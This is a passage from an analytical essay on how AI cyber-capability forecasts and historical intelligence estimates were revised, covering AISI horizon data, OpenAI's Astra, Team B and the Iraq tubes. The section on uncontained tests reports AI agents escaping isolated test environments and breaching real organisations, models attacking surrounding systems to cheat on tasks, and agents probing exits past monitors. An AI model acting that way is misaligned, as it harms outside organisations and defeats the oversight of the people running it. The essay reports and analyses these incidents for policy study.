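| 8 months | November 2025 | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | February 2026 | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 23 months |

The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If the November estimate covered a longer period, some of the difference between the two comes from their starting dates. The institute made the February estimate internally and described it in the May post, so for about three months its staff were working with a faster rate than the one outsiders knew.

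By then two models had substantially exceeded both estimated trends, according to the AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. Each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. The institute said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. If Mythos Preview's time horizon was about eight hours, the horizon had grown in roughly six months by as much as the faster estimate predicted for almost two years.

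The institute could not give a firm figure, because its longest task takes only twelve hours and the models failed very few of its tasks. It also has few measurements of how long people take on the six longest tasks. The two models that beat the trend came from rival companies but were tested on the same tasks, so their results are not independent evidence. If the six longest tasks happen to suit AI, both results are too high.

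However, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. The published figures therefore understate what a model could do for an attacker who can pay for more tokens, as the institute acknowledges in the post. The trend was reasonably robust, since leaving out any one of the earlier models kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

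### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order, so the AI Security Institute also builds small imitation company networks and tells models to take them over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human about twenty hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. No model finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

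In May the institute tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not confined to one family of models. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, since a single success shows that a model can do it. Within weeks, an official who had read only the April report would have been wrong about what Mythos Preview could do, although its name had not changed.

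The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with a foothold inside. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulations did not test whether models could overcome strong defences, which is where earlier sceptics expected attackers to struggle.

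### Whether the new models broke the trend

Arguably, nothing unusual happened in the spring of 2026. METR, an American non-profit, measures the same kind of horizon for software engineering. Using METR's data, the AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. These equal growth of about 7.2 and 8 times a year, too small a difference to suggest a break in the trend. On this view, the November estimate was too slow, and the models of 2026 were roughly what an observer of software engineering should have expected.

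The institute's results partly support this view. On individual hacking tasks, Mythos Preview was not much better than other recent models, and stood out mainly when it had to link many steps into one attack. But METR's tasks were becoming too easy. METR considers any horizon above sixteen hours measured with its current tests to be unreliable, so a large jump could have looked like a small one. Both sides agree that progress was much faster than a doubling every eight months.

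Forecasters who study AI more generally have also tended to guess low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. Both groups thought this unlikely, but the outcome favours the specialists by

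8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7 to 1

In a 2026 survey on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was also substantially underestimating progress. In a separate survey that June, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. Nobody will be able to check that forecast for a long time, whereas the makers of the British forecast replaced it after three months.

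These forecasts all concern what a model can do in a test. Forecasts of real-world damage have often been too high, as with warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor," so underestimates of test performance don't show that damage is being underestimated too.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on the same scale, High and Critical, it uses for biology. At the end of 2025, it defined High as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or to help meaningfully with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. It said it was planning as though each new model might reach that level. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

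On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical. Staff had come to this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

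OpenAI used almost the same words in 2025 about biology, where the doubt lasted. This time the doubt was resolved in 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that Astra is the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on one public test, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from security flaws disclosed that summer. Specialists also had Astra attack well-protected software, and it succeeded. Irregular, an outside firm that worked with OpenAI, found a large improvement as well. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

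The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. It also judged that its safeguards were now sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra two days later, with the most advanced hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. Raising its estimate to the top of the scale led to a delay of a few weeks.

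### Tests that were not contained

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic contradicted developers' assumption that whatever a model did in a test would stay inside the test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models, working without their usual safeguards in what was meant to be an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of a model acting on their own) had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

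A single escape refutes the belief that tests are sealed, but it can't show how often escapes happen. OpenAI was poorly placed to know. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. Part of the evidence was missing because nobody had thought it worth collecting, as with the American planners who did not study fire. OpenAI later reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

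After the July incident, OpenAI halted much of its research computing, and on 18 August it announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also built a test of whether a model would cheat by attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

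That was a good result for Astra, but it did not cover OpenAI's other models. In September an internal research model got out of a training environment and reached the internet. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but it probably happened on 20 September, when OpenAI's pause in training began. That start date follows from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which says that training resumed on 1 October. In late September OpenAI also held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorised scope reliably enough. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor came out on 17 November.

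OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, this time without any internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had set its own agents to look for ways out, and that they found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had a limited connection. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several more. OpenAI said the agents had found no easy route that they could use without its monitors noticing. Removing the connection was still the sounder remedy, because it makes the company less dependent on its estimate of how well the monitors work.

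### Why these estimates moved so fast

The Air Staff kept its casualty ratio for sixteen years, and belief in the missile gap lasted about four. The British institute changed its estimate in three months, mainly because it gave every new model the same kind of test and had published a number that a result could contradict. Nobody had much to lose by giving up the slower figure, either, because no large programme depended on it.

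The failures were also public and harder to dismiss than a test score, which an analyst can discount as artificial. Hugging Face was a real company, and it announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

It also helped that the developers held the evidence. The American estimators of 1960 had to wait for a satellite to photograph Soviet launchers, while OpenAI could test Astra one day and pause work on it the next. But everyone else has to rely on what the companies choose to disclose, and calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

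Ferguson's suspicion explains these revisions poorly, though it is reasonable as a general rule. The British institute, which sells nothing, found the same rapid improvement. OpenAI's caution also hampered its own work, since the pauses delayed its research and the new monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### What governments did with the estimates

Governments revised their view of the threat nearly as fast as the companies did. On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no secret sources for this. They may have relied on the same published tests as everyone else, in which case their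 warning gives those tests official backing but is not further evidence of the threat.

Government defence plans moved more slowly than AI capabilities. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national defence system that may take five years. Even at the slow rate of November 2025, the length of task a model can manage would double seven times in that period. Restricting access to the strongest models would not give defenders five years. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best model anyone could download was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

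In the United States, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which officials could examine powerful models before release. On 29 September, nine days after OpenAI's second pause began, he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits. The controls are partly meant to stop models from hacking systems or gaining unintended access to them, so the summer's incidents evidently influenced the text.

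The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of its four layers sets a level of capability at which a company must stop, so a government could sign it without deciding how dangerous the models were. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration's fear of falling behind China also counted against anything stricter. The accord's defenders could answer that existing law still applies. The FTC is investigating several AI companies, and a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how liability law might apply to them and is due to report around the beginning of February 2027.

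Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set some deadlines. Setting them had taken longer than OpenAI took to stop and restart its most advanced training twice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date too.

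The day before the meeting, American agencies had disclosed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) signed that statement, but in a separate one the same day it called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. In June Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to complete the same move.

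The two statements can be reconciled, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so even a weakness that nobody can exploit today is a reason to hurry. But Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an official would not say which companies had found the weaknesses, and it remains unclear how serious they are. Until the companies or the NSA publish the weaknesses, outside cryptographers cannot tell which statement is nearer the truth.

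## Procedures meant to keep assessments open to revision, and how they performed

The British AI Security Institute could correct its hacking forecast within months because it got fresh evidence from every new model. Most institutions rarely get such evidence, so they rely on procedures to keep their estimates open to revision. These have included bringing in outsiders, recording dissents, training analysts in formal methods, scoring forecasts and writing powers of review into law. A procedure can work as intended and still change nothing, as when Israel's devil's advocate unit gave correct warnings in September 2023.

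### Outside challenge: Team B

In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let outsiders assess Soviet strategic forces using the intelligence agencies' secret data. The agencies' analysts were called Team A. There were three outside panels, but "Team B" usually refers to the one that studied Soviet aims.

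Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led this panel. Its other members were Professor William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of RAND, and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Its five advisers included Paul Wolfowitz, then at the US arms control agency, and Paul Nitze, who had helped write the alarming Gaither Report of 1957. Pipes already hoped to recruit Nitze when the panel first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

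*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel's report, now public in the CIA's archive, acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel had at most twelve weeks to decide whether one could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed.

A panel chosen in this way was very likely to answer yes. If it would do so 95% of the time when Soviet aims were more ambitious and 85% of the time when they were not, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1. The verdict by itself should therefore have changed hardly anyone's mind, and only the panel's particular arguments could do that.

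Team B mainly argued that the agencies counted weapons carefully but neglected what Soviet leaders wrote and said about strategy. It said analysts had filled the gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent thinks as one's own side does. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they supposed that the Soviets did too. Team B held that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980–83.

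Team B's passage on submarines shows how the panel handled missing evidence. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on finding submerged submarines by means other than sound, such as magnetism or wakes, but American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might have already deployed one. But research often fails, so heavy spending without a visible result was also to be expected if the technology did not work. The panel's objection to the agencies' confident forecast that the Soviets had little chance of success for ten years was more reasonable. As far as is known, the Soviets never obtained a system that could reliably find American missile submarines in the open ocean.

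Team B also forecast that the Soviets would build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had just over 20 in service in 1976, so reaching that total would have meant building nearly 70 a year. The actual number in 1984 was about 235. The panel had dismissed the idea that economic trouble was restraining Soviet forces, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons procurement had hardly grown since the mid-1970s.

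Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, connecting it with Washington's turn away from the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. His supporters say that Team B was right about what mattered most, the Soviet view of nuclear war. The evidence from the Soviet side is mixed. In interviews that John Hines and colleagues published in 1995, former officers described serious planning to fight a nuclear war, as Pipes had claimed. They also recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was visibly frightened when he had to take part in a simulated launch in 1972. Team B tended to treat the general staff's plans and the political leaders' views as the same, although a general staff may plan to win a war that its leaders dread. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some of the faults Team B identified still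 affect American assessments.

In a draft memorandum of February 1977, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an intelligence official considered whether the report was "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The Senate Intelligence Committee reached much the same view in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. It approved of outside review and accepted some of the criticisms, especially on technical questions, but found that the panel on Soviet aims had represented only one segment of opinion. It did not try to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union.

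It is hard to say how much the exercise affected policy. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks whether the exercise contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. Several members campaigned publicly for higher spending and later served under President Reagan, but they might have done so even if they had not seen the secret data. A second panel of people inclined to think the threat smaller would have made the exercise a much better test.

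### Recorded dissent: the 2002 estimate on Iraq

Agencies can record dissents in a National Intelligence Estimate, as the armed services did over the missile gap. Several agencies dissented in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, and they were closer to the truth than the majority. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, gives a full account in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

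The error of 2002 began with an earlier underestimate. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no co-ordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had one and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. This gave them good reason to put little weight on a failure to find evidence in Iraq, but for some years they drew no further conclusion from it. As late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken major steps to restart the programme.

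In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA believed the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The tubes had the same alloy and exact dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were too narrow and too thick-walled to make good centrifuges. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, though about 10,000 to 14,000 would have produced a bomb a year.

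The CIA drew support from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, which said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But the center's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

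Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. It would have said so whether or not this was true, so the statement was almost no evidence either way. The Army's analysts called it "a poorly disguised cover story" and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose. The CIA's nuclear analysts later told the commission that only a very well-placed human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Analysts had worried in 2002 about another surprise like the one in 1991, and they had gone from distrusting searches that found nothing to treating signs of innocence as evidence of guilt.

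| Agency | What the tubes were for | Whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | At most a limited effort |

The Department of Energy's dissent was weaker than it looked, because its experts rejected the tubes, which most agencies considered the compelling evidence, but the department still accepted the conclusion about the programme. It relied on reports about magnets, balancing machines, scientists, suspect sites and uranium from Africa. The uranium report turned out to rest on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau disagreed about both the tubes and the programme.

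The CIA repeatedly told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The majority did not change its view before the invasion in March 2003. Recording a dissent preserves a better answer and lets later readers see who gave it, but it does not require anyone to resolve the disagreement. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the estimate.

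The WMD Commission also found that analysts built one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the earlier one. It called this "layering", and dissent could not easily correct it. As with the four claims about China's race for AI, a chain of judgments can be doubtful as a whole even when each one is likely. If three judgments are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%, but a reader who sees only the last may take it to be 80% likely.

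The agencies' estimate that Iraq held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from its capacity to produce them. They judged that Iraq had added much of this stock in the past year, because satellite pictures showed more activity at ammunition depots. But the United States had more than doubled its imaging of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, and analysts did not know how much the imaging had increased. Some of the apparent rise in activity may have come from taking more pictures. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They changed their minds because of reports about biological weapons that a source code-named Curveball had made up.

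To prevent this, the commission recommended formal groups to argue against the prevailing view. It added that these groups must not argue only for a harder line, a flaw it saw in Team B. It also wanted individual analysts to weigh alternative hypotheses as each piece of evidence came in.

### Structured analysis: competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies already had a technique for keeping assessments open to revision. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed "analysis of competing hypotheses" to stop analysts from collecting support for the answer they already favoured. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others.

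The aluminium tubes make a small example, filled in here largely as the Department of Energy might have done:

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy is very strong | Consistent | Consistent |
| The dimensions match Iraq's 1996 rockets | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Centrifuge use would require substantial changes | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Iraq demands very precise manufacture | Consistent | Inconsistent |
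| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **2** | **1** |

The rocket explanation leads by two to one. The first and last rows are consistent with both explanations, so the analyst can ignore them, which would have eliminated the supposed cover story as evidence. But the Army's analysts would have marked the alloy as inconsistent with rockets, and they did not know that the dimensions matched. With those changes, the centrifuge explanation leads by two to one. The table helps an analyst compare explanations, but it can't make up for missing or incorrect information about rockets.

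*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, received half a day's training in the technique and then used it, while the others worked as they liked. All of them had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve traits were in each. By Bayes' rule, the man was most likely to be a Conda (46%), ahead of the Dengo (31%), the Bango (15%) and the Acanda (8%).

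| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The technique made no visible difference to accuracy, but with so few analysts the experiment does not rule out a useful gain. The true effect could lie anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. The neglect of the tribes' sizes is more worrying. Dividing each final probability by the tribe's share of the population shows how far the traits favoured that tribe, which is about 1.5 for the Conda (46 / 30) and 1.6 for the Acanda (8 / 5). So someone who ignored the sizes would have had no reason to prefer the Conda, the right answer, to the Acanda, who made up only 5% of the population. Heuer's method has no step for taking such prior odds into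 account.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each explanation. Most also counted the evidence in favour, so the experiment tested the method as analysts use it after brief training, not as Heuer intended it. A defender could also object that information in real cases is less clear and complete. But Dhami and colleagues argued that a method that doesn't help when information is clear and complete is unlikely to help when it is ambiguous or false.

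Other experiments have also found little benefit. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. The trained group's probabilities broke the rules of probability more often and were slightly less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received evidence. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case. With or without training, the students looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the trained group said they had used the table. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports another experiment in which the method did not improve probability judgments.

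The main favourable result for Heuer's method comes from Lehner and colleagues' 2008 study of 24 people. The method reduced confirmation bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, who had shown less bias to begin with. The American and British governments have nevertheless both recommended the method in their handbooks. The British handbook actually describes a different method, in which analysts score how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

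### Scored forecasts: the Good Judgment Project

Agencies could check whether a technique works if they routinely compared their forecasts with what happened. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won easily.

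The tournament used the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% ten times and is right eight times averages

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

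Always saying 50% would score 0.25. (The project added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

The project assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, so it could measure what helped. Training that took less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. Working in teams, grouping the best forecasters together and giving more weight to forecasts from people with good records also helped. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

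The evidence is weaker for the claim that the project's best forecasters were 30% more accurate than analysts with access to secret intelligence. Much of the difference may come from the project's better formula for combining individual forecasts. In a comment on a related study of the intelligence agencies' own prediction market, Mandel (2019) advised readers to be "somewhat skeptical" because of weaknesses in the study's methods. He still recommended that the agencies monitor their accuracy openly and try combining and recalibrating analysts' forecasts. That advice has better experimental support than the competing-hypotheses table.

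Scoring works badly for rare threats, which are the subject of most of the doctrines described so far. Suppose that each of a hundred unrelated threats has a 1% chance of occurring this year. One forecaster correctly says 1% for all of them, and another says 0%. The chance that none occurs is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In that case the forecaster who said "never" gets a perfect score and beats the one who was right. On average the better forecaster scores higher, but by only 0.0001 a question. It would take about 1,600 independent questions to distinguish that advantage clearly from luck, and no government faces that many independent threats of surprise attack.

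Forecasters can instead answer questions about earlier steps, such as whether a rival will test a missile by July or whether a model will pass a particular test. The answers come soon enough to score. But a good record on such questions is only indirect evidence that a forecaster is right about the catastrophe. Most of the tournament's questions also closed within a year, so it provided little evidence of how accurate forecasts are over a decade.

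### Scheduled review: computing thresholds for AI

Legislators who regulate AI have to define which models are dangerous before anyone can measure the danger well. They have mostly used the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. A developer can estimate this in advance with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

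President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No public model was known to have used that many at the time. That December, European negotiators chose a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the AI Act. The European Commission said this would cover the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Both thresholds reflected the size of the leading models in 2023, and nobody had measured how much computing makes a model dangerous.

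Just over a year later, the success of DeepSeek's R1 showed how rough the European measure was. The model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. The threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over thirty models above 10²⁵ operations.

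| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | The commerce secretary | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The European Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | No sign of a change |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

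New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. California and New York therefore kept the figure from Biden's order after a change of government, rather than evidence about AI, had ended the order.

The EU allows exceptions to its threshold. A developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous enough to need the extra duties, and the Commission can apply those duties to a model below it. This lets officials correct a mistake about one model without reopening the law. But no one has to use the power to revise the threshold itself. California's yearly advice comes closer to a real review, because officials have to look at the definition even when no one has complained. The legislature can ignore their advice, and there is no record yet to judge the arrangement by.

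### AI in Britain's national risk planning

National risk registers are also meant to keep assessments under review. Officials regularly update Britain's register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. It also treats AI as a chronic risk, a lasting source of other problems, rather than an acute one that could cause a sudden emergency.

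A minimum likelihood fits badly with the decision rule given earlier, because it excludes risks regardless of the size of the loss. Britain has about 69 million people. A one in 200,000 yearly chance of killing them all would mean an expected loss of about 345 lives a year, yet the assessment would leave that risk out. Officials would also need a fairly precise probability to know that a risk was below the minimum, and they don't have one for a new technology.

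The government can also be unprepared for a risk that is on the register. Pandemic influenza was at the top from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not allowed for a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads widely through people without symptoms.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments should ask what they would need to be able to do in many different emergencies. For example, they could ask who would notice if a model copied itself onto rented computers, and who could legally order a shutdown. Britain already has a suitable process, the National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and included a red team for the first time. But no department is yet responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require.

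This approach, like Israel's new strategy of being ready for a surprise war, is attractive because it depends less on a correct forecast. There is little evidence for it so far. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 possible government capabilities, and they did the rating themselves. Co-ordination between institutions ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, but they treat the ranking as tentative.

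Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when probabilities are missing, the choice of scenarios takes their place. The United States prepared fifteen national planning scenarios in the mid-2000s, and twelve of them concerned terrorism. The resulting list of capabilities favoured that threat, and the scenarios continued to shape the list long after the dangers had changed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to agree in advance on the signs that would make them revise their scenarios, much as Jervis advised in 1968.
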